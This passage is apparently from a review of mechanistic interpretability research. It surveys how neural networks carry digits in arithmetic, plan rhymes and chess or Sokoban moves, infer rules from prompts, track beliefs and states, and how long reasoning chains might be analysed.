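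$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \text{digit}_k = (s_k + r_k) \bmod 10, \qquad r_{k+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{s_k + r_k}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

A mistake in one carry can therefore spoil every later column.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) found that small transformers with ordinary training got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right. They learned the outer digits but not the middle ones, which depend on the most products. A two-layer model reached 100% when its training included the written intermediate steps at first and then gradually removed them.

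In the successful model, first-layer heads attend to pairs of digits, one from each number, and store information about their product at various positions in the prompt. When the model writes a digit of the answer, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the products it needs. A simple probe could read the column total, including the carry, much more accurately from this model than from the failed one. The researchers then gave an ordinary model an extra training signal for predicting this running total, and it learned the task perfectly without any written working, which is good evidence that they had identified what the failed model lacked. They describe their reverse-engineering as partial, and it explains which products reach each digit better than it explains how the model adds them and works out the carry.

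In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) looked for the carry inside six-layer models they trained on the same task without written working. Putting a space between digits raised accuracy from 1% (one run) to 89% (the best of three runs). The model predicts each answer digit from the space before it, and at that position the carry appears as an angle on a ring. These models write the leftmost digit first, so they can't work out a carry from digits they have already written.

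To test whether the model uses the ring, the researchers paired problems with different carries, 5 in one and 10 in the other, and the same column sum where possible. They patched the vector at the relevant space from the first problem into the second. Patching after the fifth layer produced the digit implied by the new carry in 84% of cases for the fourth digit from the right, but in only 15% for the fifth. In earlier layers, the carry for the fifth digit had more effect at the neighbouring space, where the model predicts the digit to its left, so the model seems to assemble the carry there before passing it on.

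This experiment comes closer than the other studies to tracing a carry, but because the column sums matched, it can't distinguish the carry from the column total that includes it. Satariyan and colleagues also didn't identify the heads that move the carry or explain how the model computes it. The importance of the spaces suggests that some of the difficulty comes from how the numbers are written. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues this more strongly. When the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on its neighbours, and the paper reports that a model with 321 parameters is enough.

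Evidence from large language models is more limited. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits of a sum, and tested whether they also pass on the carry. One experiment patched the tens circuit from 347 + 482 = 829 into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer would become 528 if the circuit controlled only the tens digit, and 628 if it also passed on the carry. The results suggest that the digit circuits work largely independently and that some other mechanism handles carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found a trace of the carry in large models that add several numbers. Their internal vectors form a group for each output digit, and within each group they separate according to the incoming carry. This shows where the carry information is, but not how one column's carry leads to the next.

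Models' errors are indirect evidence that carrying is a weak point. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on long additions and found that they did worse as the numbers grew. Most mistakes came from misaligning the two numbers or from borderline carries, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. Together they made up 62.9% of errors for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The borderline mistakes looked largely independent of one another, so a model that gets each such carry wrong with probability $p$ has a chance of about $(1-p)^n$ of getting all $n$ right. If $p$ were 2%, for example, that chance would be 82% for ten borderline carries and 36% for fifty.

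Nobody appears to have traced a carry through several dependent digits in a large general-purpose model. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors in such models, leaves patching and ablation to future work. The experiments it proposes would test whether a model still represents a result as odd or even when its information about the last digit has degraded, rather than how it carries digits.

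## Choosing a later word or move in advance

In written multiplication, each digit depends on values worked out before it, but in ordinary text a word can also depend on one that comes later. A person who writes "an" before "accountant" must already have some idea of the noun. A language model, which writes one token at a time, might choose the noun first and fit the earlier words to it, or it might write "an" first and then find a noun that fits.

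### What counts as planning

Earlier studies often took a model to be planning if a probe could read its later output from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this is too weak. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but it doesn't need a plan. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

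- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at some point after the very next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model might already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". That would not be backward planning, because the model would write "is" whichever city came next.

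Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature represents a plan. A feature counts as a plan if its direction promotes a later token, and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. They call it improvisation if the feature matters only immediately before the later token appears.

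### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known example of planning in a language model is a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, important parts of the circuit were at the line break, before the second line began. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later contributed to the choice of the final word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the graph to show improvisation, with features for the rhyme and the topic combining to favour "rabbit" only when the model reached the final word.

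When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features in Haiku itself, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also tried suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line-break token.

The evidence for backward planning comes from the word "like", whose graph contains the same "rabbit" features. These promote features for comparisons, and without them the comparison disappears from the line. The example also seems to pass the test of Nainani and colleagues, because the model then writes "a" where it would have written "like", replaces "starving" with "powerful", and no longer writes "rabbit".

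In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". The line leads naturally to "green" but no longer rhymes, so the injection overrode the need to rhyme. The 70% therefore measures how well these features can control a line, not how often Haiku plans one. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned the word, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

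A plan that consists of one candidate word is still partly tied to tokens. The "green" feature is active at the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, so it represents something close to a word, although in one published example injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare". The other ties to tokens are weaker. The injection worked in unrelated poems that didn't have to match position by position, and the researchers looked at whole lines as well as the final token. The planned word also works as an intermediate value, since it affects the words before it.

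### Looking for the same plan in open models

Haiku is a closed model, so other researchers have looked for planning in open ones. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of the model's features passed their test for planning. Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step, when cues from the sound and from "had to" seemed to combine. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku.

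The same small model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. To sort a list of pairs by their second element, it had to write code containing `x[1]`. Features that promote "1" were active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this part of the code. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. Of 60 tasks the model could solve, the researchers classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. The other 36 received neither label, sometimes because the later token was already in the prompt or because suppression produced nonsense. Some features that passed the test for planning also promoted mostly unrelated tokens, so even the 13 planned cases are uncertain.

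The base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 tasks classified as improvised but only 7 of the 13 classified as planned. It often planned too, but for the wrong token. In one task, its features promoted both the "2" needed for the right formula and a minus sign that led to a wrong one. Suppressing the minus sign gave the right formula.

Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with size, using Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model should complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". Switching off such noun features made "an" less likely, and making them five times as strong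 helped models that had got it wrong. These interventions had much weaker effects when the researchers blocked the route through other features, which suggests that the noun features raise the score of "an" largely through those other features rather than directly.

Working out a later word and using it to choose the words before it seem to be separate skills. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but they might still write "there are 1 dog". This planning also extends only one word ahead.

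Couplets require a longer plan, and the Qwen models mostly failed the second condition on them. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and kept the steering on, the model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original line as after the altered one. The circuits suggest this is because the model writes most of the second line without using the rhyme. When it detects that the line is nearly over, its attention heads retrieve the sound from the end of the first line.

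*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more positive conclusion and describes implicit planning as a universal mechanism. The researchers steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters towards different rhymes. Their steering vector is the average difference between activations for first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

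In a test for backward planning, each model received only the second line, with its last word removed, and had to supply a new last word. If the line had been written to lead up to a rhyme, the model should often find that rhyme again without the first line. Every model did so more often than chance. Lines steered toward a new rhyme led back to it about as often as ordinary lines led back to the original one.

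Both studies include Qwen-3 models, so a difference between model families can't fully explain the disagreement. The tests also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while they compared the two lines, which may have hidden some of the help the wording gave. In the test by Maar and colleagues, the model could use only the wording. But that test also counts rhymes the model set up at the last moment, since "bathed in a golden" is enough to suggest "light". Hanna and Ameisen also found features for "night" that became active shortly before larger models wrote "in the night". The results are compatible if models commonly prepare a rhyme over the last few words but seldom shape a whole line around it.

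Steering at the last word of the first line worked for all 23 models, but it also has another problem. If an intervention turns "fright" into a word like "fear", the rhyme will change even in a model that uses that word only when it produces the rhyme. The line break is a better place to test whether a model chooses the rhyme in advance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) patched activations at both places, using pairs of first lines that ended in different rhymes. The table gives the share of second lines that took the new rhyme when they patched all layers at once.

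| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

A probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. A successful probe therefore isn't enough to establish planning. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Patching just these heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% from replacing the whole vector at the best layer. The experiment used only five pairs of lines. It scored the rhyme but not the words before it, so it tests only forward planning.

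Maar and colleagues likewise found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Planning improves with size within the Qwen family, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lacks a mechanism that a much smaller Gemma model has, so size is evidently not the only factor. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training explains the difference.

These studies test plans within a line of verse, a short answer or a short program. Other researchers have read the topic of an upcoming paragraph from a model's activations, but that isn't evidence of a plan by Hanna and Ameisen's definition. Ma and Rui leave prose, longer code and multi-step reasoning to future work.

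### Looking ahead in chess

Unlike a rhyme plan, which contains a single item, a plan in a game is a sequence of moves, each depending on the ones before it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such sequences in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. They switched off the search and studied only the network that proposes a move, a transformer with 109 million parameters. It processes the board in a single pass and treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token.

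Strong play alone doesn't prove look-ahead, since a network might recognise good moves by their appearance. The researchers therefore kept only the 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, something inside it should represent the rook's move before it moves the knight.

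They tested this with patching. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly in a way that affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original, one square at a time. In the middle layers, the square where the third move would end (h4 in the example) mattered far more than most others. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the one where the first move ends, patching the most important of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

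The researchers also found a likely way for information about a future move to influence the current one. One attention head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Removing that connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe correctly predicted the best third move 92% of the time. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply didn't capture on the first move's square, so part of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices.

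Later work found that the look-ahead is longer and less regular than this. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on what it calls "forgotten puzzles" and concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead. Finding a planning mechanism is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

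### Building and revising a route in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to work out a route first. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of how boxes move. The paper sets a stricter standard for planning than the rhyme studies do, requiring the agent to form a sequence of future actions, evaluate it by predicting the consequences, and act on the result.

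For every square, the researchers trained a probe to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and another to predict how the agent would next step onto it. Across the whole board, the predictions form arrows that usually connect each box to a target. The agent runs its network several times before each move, so the researchers could watch the arrows develop. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often at the same time. In some levels the agent began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

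They then changed the agent's plans in levels built with a short and a long route. They added the probe's "never" direction at squares on the short route and pointed the agent towards the long one. When they did this at the last of the network's three layers, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

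*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how a Sokoban network builds its routes. Each of the network's path channels represents a direction and holds one number per square, with a high number meaning that a box on that square will be pushed in that direction. The weights between these channels encode how each move changes a box's position, so they extend a route square by square from either end. An obstacle puts a negative value into the channel, and the same weights carry that value back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can take over. The paper thus explains how the network extends and abandons a plan as well as where it stores one, though the researchers describe their account as partial.

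### Why a sentence is harder than a board

The games made these plans easier to verify. The rules define what counts as a move, and a chess puzzle has a known best line to compare with the network's activations. In Sokoban, the researchers could label every square by watching what the agent later did. Both kinds of network also store information about each square at a matching place in their activations, so the researchers knew where to look for each step. Leela, for example, has a place for h4 before any piece moves there.

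A language model has no token position for a word it hasn't written, so it has to store any plan for that word at earlier tokens, as Haiku does at the line break. The text doesn't show which token holds the plan. A sentence can also reach the same ending in many ways, so there is rarely one right sequence of intermediate words to look for. The couplet studies avoid part of this problem by using rhyme, which limits the last word and is easy to check. None of them shows a model predicting how a line would turn out and rejecting it, as the Sokoban agent seems to do with a blocked route. Haiku may never compare its two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", in this way.

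Training may also affect how much a language model plans. In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of an existing text. If it fails to predict the "an" before "accountant", the text still supplies the right article, so the mistake doesn't make the next word harder to predict. In Sokoban, a bad push stays on the board and affects later moves. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a language model continues from its own output, may put more pressure on it to plan.

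## Inferring a rule or tracking a state from the prompt

A planned word such as "rabbit" means the same thing in every poem, so a model can have a feature for it before reading the prompt. Other tasks depend on information that only the prompt contains. A model should complete "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" with "late", and "hot: chaud, tall: grand, early:" with "tôt". Both prompts end with the same word, so the model has to work out from the examples whether to give an opposite or a translation. It also has to use the prompt to keep track of characters in a story, since "Bob" may have filled the cup in one story and never seen it in the next.

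A unit that responds to a fixed token can't represent a rule or state that depends on the prompt, because the same token has different roles in different prompts. These tasks therefore test whether a model uses abstract variables, even when the answer is one word and the prompts come from a template.

### A vector that stands for a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the place where a model represents the task that a list of examples demonstrates. Their method has four steps:

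1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving opposites, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers, so that "hot" might go with "short" and the examples no longer show what the task is.
3. While the model processes a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the proper prompts. Record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
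4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the set $A$ of heads with the largest average effect.

If $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on prompts for task $t$, the function vector for that task is the sum

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}.$$

In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, the researchers used the same ten heads for every task. They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks: opposites, capital letters, capital cities, French translations, past tenses and plurals.

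| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model got right when it had ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. With no examples, on 34 other tasks, the vectors produced the right answer 46.1% of the time in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. The tasks are simple and most of the answers are short, so the results provide little evidence about a task such as summarising a report.

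At least some function vectors contain more than a list of likely answers. When the researchers converted the vector for capital cities directly into words, the top ones were capitals, such as Moscow and Bangkok. But the vector for opposites gave words like "lesser" and "negate", and the one for French gave nonsense. The researchers also built new vectors that matched only the top 100 words of the originals. For opposites, accuracy with no examples was 48.2% with the original vector but only 4.8% with the new one.

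Some vectors can be combined. Given a list of countries, GPT-J should be able to name the last country's capital if it can copy the last item and name the first country's capital. The researchers therefore added the vectors for those two tasks and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the combined task. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where GPT-J was correct 6% of the time, compared with 45% with examples.

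A function vector has much less effect in late layers, which suggests that later components have to use it to carry out the task. The study locates the instruction "give the opposite" but doesn't explain how the model finds the opposite of "early".

### Turning words into variables and back

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trace more of the computation for a simpler kind of rule. In this example with invented words, the third word always repeats the first:

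blick | dax | blick
wug | fep | wug
toma | zib | → toma

The researchers call this pattern ABA and also used ABB, in which the third word repeats the second. They filled the slots with random tokens from the vocabulary, so the model couldn't rely on associations between words. Ordinary token copying didn't help either, because nothing in the earlier examples was followed by "toma". Llama-3-70B still got 95% of the answers right after two examples.

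The proposed mechanism has three stages, each with its own attention heads:

1. Symbol abstraction heads act in early layers, at the third word of each example. At the second "blick", they attend to the first "blick" and mostly pick up its position in the example, not its identity. This marks the word as an instance of the variable A.
2. Symbolic induction heads act in intermediate layers, at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third word of each earlier example, where they find A both times, and predict that A comes next.
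3. Retrieval heads act in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. They attend to the word that fills the role of A in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "toma".

The main evidence comes from a patching experiment with a well-chosen second prompt:

dax | blick | blick
fep | wug | wug
zib | toma | → toma

This prompt follows the ABB rule but has the same answer. If an activation carries the word "toma", copying it into the ABA prompt should change nothing. If it carries the variable B, copying it should make the model repeat the second word of the unfinished example and answer "zib", which is wrong for both prompts. Patching the heads of the first two stages moved the logits towards "zib". For the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the ABA rule in both prompts and swapped only the last two words. Patching these heads moved the logits towards the other word, as expected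 if they carry a particular token.

The scores measure the average shift in logits over 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly, not how often the answer changed. A removal test supports the same conclusion. As the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any one stage, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of them to get that effect.

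The variables aren't perfectly abstract. The outputs of the heads in the first two stages were similar mainly when the words played the same role, but also to some extent when the words themselves were the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that this information about specific words could help explain why models reason better about some subjects than others.

They also compared these heads with those that produce function vectors. On the ABA and ABB prompts, a head's score as a symbolic induction head correlated strongly with its contribution to the function vector (r = 0.82), but hardly at all with its score as an ordinary induction head (r = 0.13). The two studies therefore seem to have found largely the same heads by different methods. The result also adds to the evidence that ordinary induction heads aren't the basis of all in-context learning.

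A follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), trained transformers from scratch on this kind of task. These models too developed symbol abstraction heads, which inferred the rule from the completed example. A rotation mechanism applied the rule to the unfinished example.

### Algebra with symbols that have no fixed meaning

In the ABA task, the model only has to notice which words match. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on a harder problem, in which each symbol stands for an element of a group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, such as adding hours on a clock. Because the symbols stand for different elements in each sequence, the model can't learn a fixed meaning for "m", whereas the small network that did modular addition could learn an angle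 for each number. The transformers still reached nearly perfect accuracy, including on groups they hadn't seen in training.

The researchers isolated three mechanisms, using sets of problems designed to test each one causally. An invented group with the elements k, m and z shows what they do:

- Commutative copying: if the prompt contains m · z = k, a dedicated head can copy k as the answer to z · m. This works when the order of the two elements doesn't matter.
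- Identity recognition: m · k = m reveals that k leaves other elements unchanged, like adding zero, so k · z must be z.
- Closure-based cancellation: the answer to m · m has to be one of the three elements. Since m · k = m and m · z = k have already used m and k, it must be z.

This is inference from the prompt, since z need not have appeared anywhere as the answer to a similar question. However, the evidence comes from transformers trained for this purpose. It shows what the architecture can learn, but a general-purpose model may handle an unfamiliar notation differently.

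### Keeping track of who knows what

A related problem for large language models is keeping track of which fact belongs to which person. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied it with a dataset of short stories called CausalToM. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The correct answer is "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when it is what Bob believes the cup contains. The dataset has four story templates, filled in from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents.

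The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95% of such questions correctly. Many smaller models did much worse; the 8-billion-parameter version got 35%. The account begins with what the researchers call ordering IDs, which mark each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story. For the question about Carla and her cup, the steps are:

1. At "coffee", the model stores the information that this is the second drink and that it goes with the second character and the second object.
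2. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model passes "second character, second object" to the end of the prompt.
3. An attention head matches this with the information stored at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
4. Later heads use "second drink" to find the word itself and copy "coffee".

The researchers call this pattern a lookback. The model puts one copy of a reference next to information it may need and another copy where it will need that information, and attention later connects the two. The first copy is like an address in a computer program, and the second is like a pointer to that address. In this example, the third and fourth steps are both lookbacks, and the fourth depends on the result of the third.

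As with the ABA patterns, the most convincing test produces an answer that neither prompt would give. The second story mentions Carla and her cup first, and her cup contains tea. The researchers copied the vector at the end of this prompt into the original run, where the right answer is "coffee". Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector carried the word itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story. At that stage the vector evidently carried "first drink", and the model looked up the word in whichever story was in the prompt.

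The original story can also state that Bob can see what Carla does, so he should know about the coffee. The model then needs a third lookback, which connects the sentence about seeing with the later question. Between layers 24 and 31, patching only one of these two places had no effect, but patching both changed "unknown" to the right drink. This fits the theory, since patching only one would leave an address and a pointer that don't match. The researchers aren't sure what information this lookback retrieves, though their evidence suggests it identifies the character being watched.

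The researchers found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. It explains several dependent steps in large general-purpose models, and its variables are not specific to beer or coffee. But every experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, and the prompt stated the rules, including that characters know only what they do or can observe. The study therefore better explains how models apply these rules than how they would recognise a false belief without being given them. When the researchers added a third character, object and drink, none of the three models reliably answered the questions about who could see whom.

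### Following a series of swaps

The containers' contents never change in these stories, so the model can store each fact once and look it up later. Tracking a changing situation is harder because the model has to combine many events. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this with permutations, much like a game in which a player has to say where each cup ended up after a shuffle. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements for three objects and for five, and trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the objects' order after each rearrangement.

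The obvious method is to update the order one move at a time. A transformer that took one layer for each move would need about 100 layers, far more than these models have. It can save layers by combining moves before it knows what they act on. For example, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 always sends the first cup to the end and moves the other two up one place, whatever is under them. If $h_{t,\ell}$ is the combined move stored at position $t$ after step $\ell$, each step joins two neighbouring stretches:

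$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1} \cdot h_{t,\,\ell-1}.$$

The combined stretch doubles from two moves to four, then eight, so seven steps are enough for 100 moves.

To find out which method the models used, the researchers changed the first move in a sequence, then restored the original activations at the start of the sequence, one layer at a time. If a model combines moves by doubling, information about the first move should spread further along the sequence at each layer, so the stretch that has to be restored should grow exponentially. They found this pattern, probes for the final order gave matching results, and there was no evidence that any model updated the order one move at a time.

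Some models added a shortcut, working out whether the objects were an odd or even number of swaps from their starting order. A model can do this by counting the odd moves (those equivalent to an odd number of swaps), and some early attention heads in these models attended mainly to such moves. With three objects, knowing whether the number is odd or even narrows the six possible orders to three, and after about two layers a probe gave the right order a probability of one third. The models then used the doubling method to choose among the three. Models without the shortcut generally did better on sequences longer than those in training.

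The order of the training data alone could determine which of the two methods a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between them, while Pythia models that had already been trained on ordinary language usually learned the plain doubling method. Even a good explanation of one model may therefore fail for another copy trained on the same examples. Li and colleagues warn that their tests can rule methods out but can't prove that a model follows one of them exactly.

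In theory, a large class of other tracking problems can be rewritten as permutations of five objects, but a language model may not rewrite them this way. The researchers leave open whether a model uses either method when it reads about a situation in ordinary language.

### What happened outside the templates

Random words and changing symbols weaken the link between internal units and particular tokens, but most of these experiments still compare prompts that match position by position. Prakash and colleagues explain why this is hard to avoid, using a story from an existing benchmark, BigToM. In the story, someone opens a gate and the released water causes a flood. If a researcher changes the story so that the gate stays closed, the rest no longer makes sense.

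They were still able to run some tests on BigToM with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one, they copied the vector at the end of a story whose answer was "thrilling plot" into an unrelated story whose answer was "almond milk". Between layers 33 and 51, the patch changed the answer to "oat milk", the other possibility in the second story. "Thrilling plot" and "oat milk" each came first in their own story, so the model seems to represent order in a way that carries over between unrelated stories.

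Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't repeat all their experiments on the BigToM stories. They also found that the model encodes the same kind of information in significantly different directions in the two datasets. A tool that finds "second drink" in the restaurant stories might therefore miss the equivalent information in BigToM, although the steps of the computation look the same.

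Todd and colleagues tested function vectors more broadly by taking them from lists of examples and adding them to GPT-J while it completed ordinary sentences. They tested the vector for opposites on five sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a real word in place of x. The vector raised the share of completions in which the opposite of that word appeared within five tokens from less than 3% to between 46% and 68%, depending on the sentence. With the vector for French, the model completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours", and in another case it went on to write the rest of the sentence in French.

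In these tests, the vector worked in sentences that looked nothing like the lists it came from, and the answer no longer had to be the next token. But the researchers supplied the vector and kept adding it as the model wrote. The tests show that the model can use a function vector in ordinary text, but not how often it forms one there on its own.

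## Reasoning written out over many tokens

Most of the experiments so far cover only a few tokens. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, may write thousands of tokens before it answers a hard question. Its developers trained it to produce a long chain of thought, in which it tries an approach, calculates, rechecks results and starts again. Intermediate values like "Texas", which researchers had to look for inside the model, now often appear in the text. But the computation is spread over many runs of the network, which makes it harder to explain.

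### Why circuits stop at one token

Later runs can use the results of earlier ones in two ways:

- Through the text: if the model writes "19", that token enters the later computation at the first layer.
- Through the activations: attention heads at later positions can read what the model computed at earlier ones, including information that it never put into words.

Information that stays in the activations can only move to later layers, because a head in layer 29, for example, reads what earlier positions contained after layer 28. If the model writes the information out as text, it enters again at the first layer, as with "Texas" in the two-hop questions.

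A circuit normally covers one run. Barez and colleagues observe that most circuit-discovery methods explain one specific token. Their examples range from the procedure that deletes connections in turn to attribution graphs, and include a 2026 method that Barez helped develop. They consider this limitation an open challenge, not a fundamental barrier.

Some papers on "reasoning" still study only single-word answers. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (Zhang, Hu and Wang, 2025) aims to trace a model's "thought process" in multi-step tasks, but its test is the sentence about two names, which GPT-2 completes with a single name. Zhang, Hu and Wang analysed only the computation that happens before the model writes anything. They found circuits with 1–2% of the model's connections that recovered at least 85% of its performance, then estimated how much each word of the prompt mattered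 at each layer.

A researcher could try to explain a long answer by joining circuits. If a model writes a formula and then its value, 419,430, a graph for the value should lead back to the formula's tokens, and graphs for those tokens might show why the model chose that formula. But each token depends on many others, so the number of graphs and the gaps in the explanation grow quickly. If each link explained 80% of what it should and these fractions multiplied, a chain of ten links would explain about 11%.

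Reasoning models also usually pick at random among the likely next tokens, so the same question can produce a different chain each time. Much of the detail in a perfect explanation of one chain could therefore be about wording that was chosen by chance.

### Replacing one sentence at a time

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, analyse reasoning by sentence instead of by token. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to reason like the much larger R1. They chose ten difficult maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect reasoning chain for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

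To measure how much a sentence $S$ matters, they use these steps:

1. Cut the chain just before $S$ and let the model continue 100 times, writing a new sentence $T$ and everything after it. Record the final answers.
2. Do the same with $S$ left in place.
3. Drop the continuations in which $T$ means much the same as $S$, according to a separate model that compares sentences.
4. Measure how far the two sets of answers differ.

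If $p(a)$ is the share of continuations that reach answer $a$ after the original sentence, and $q(a)$ the share after a different one, the importance of $S$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_a q(a)\,\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

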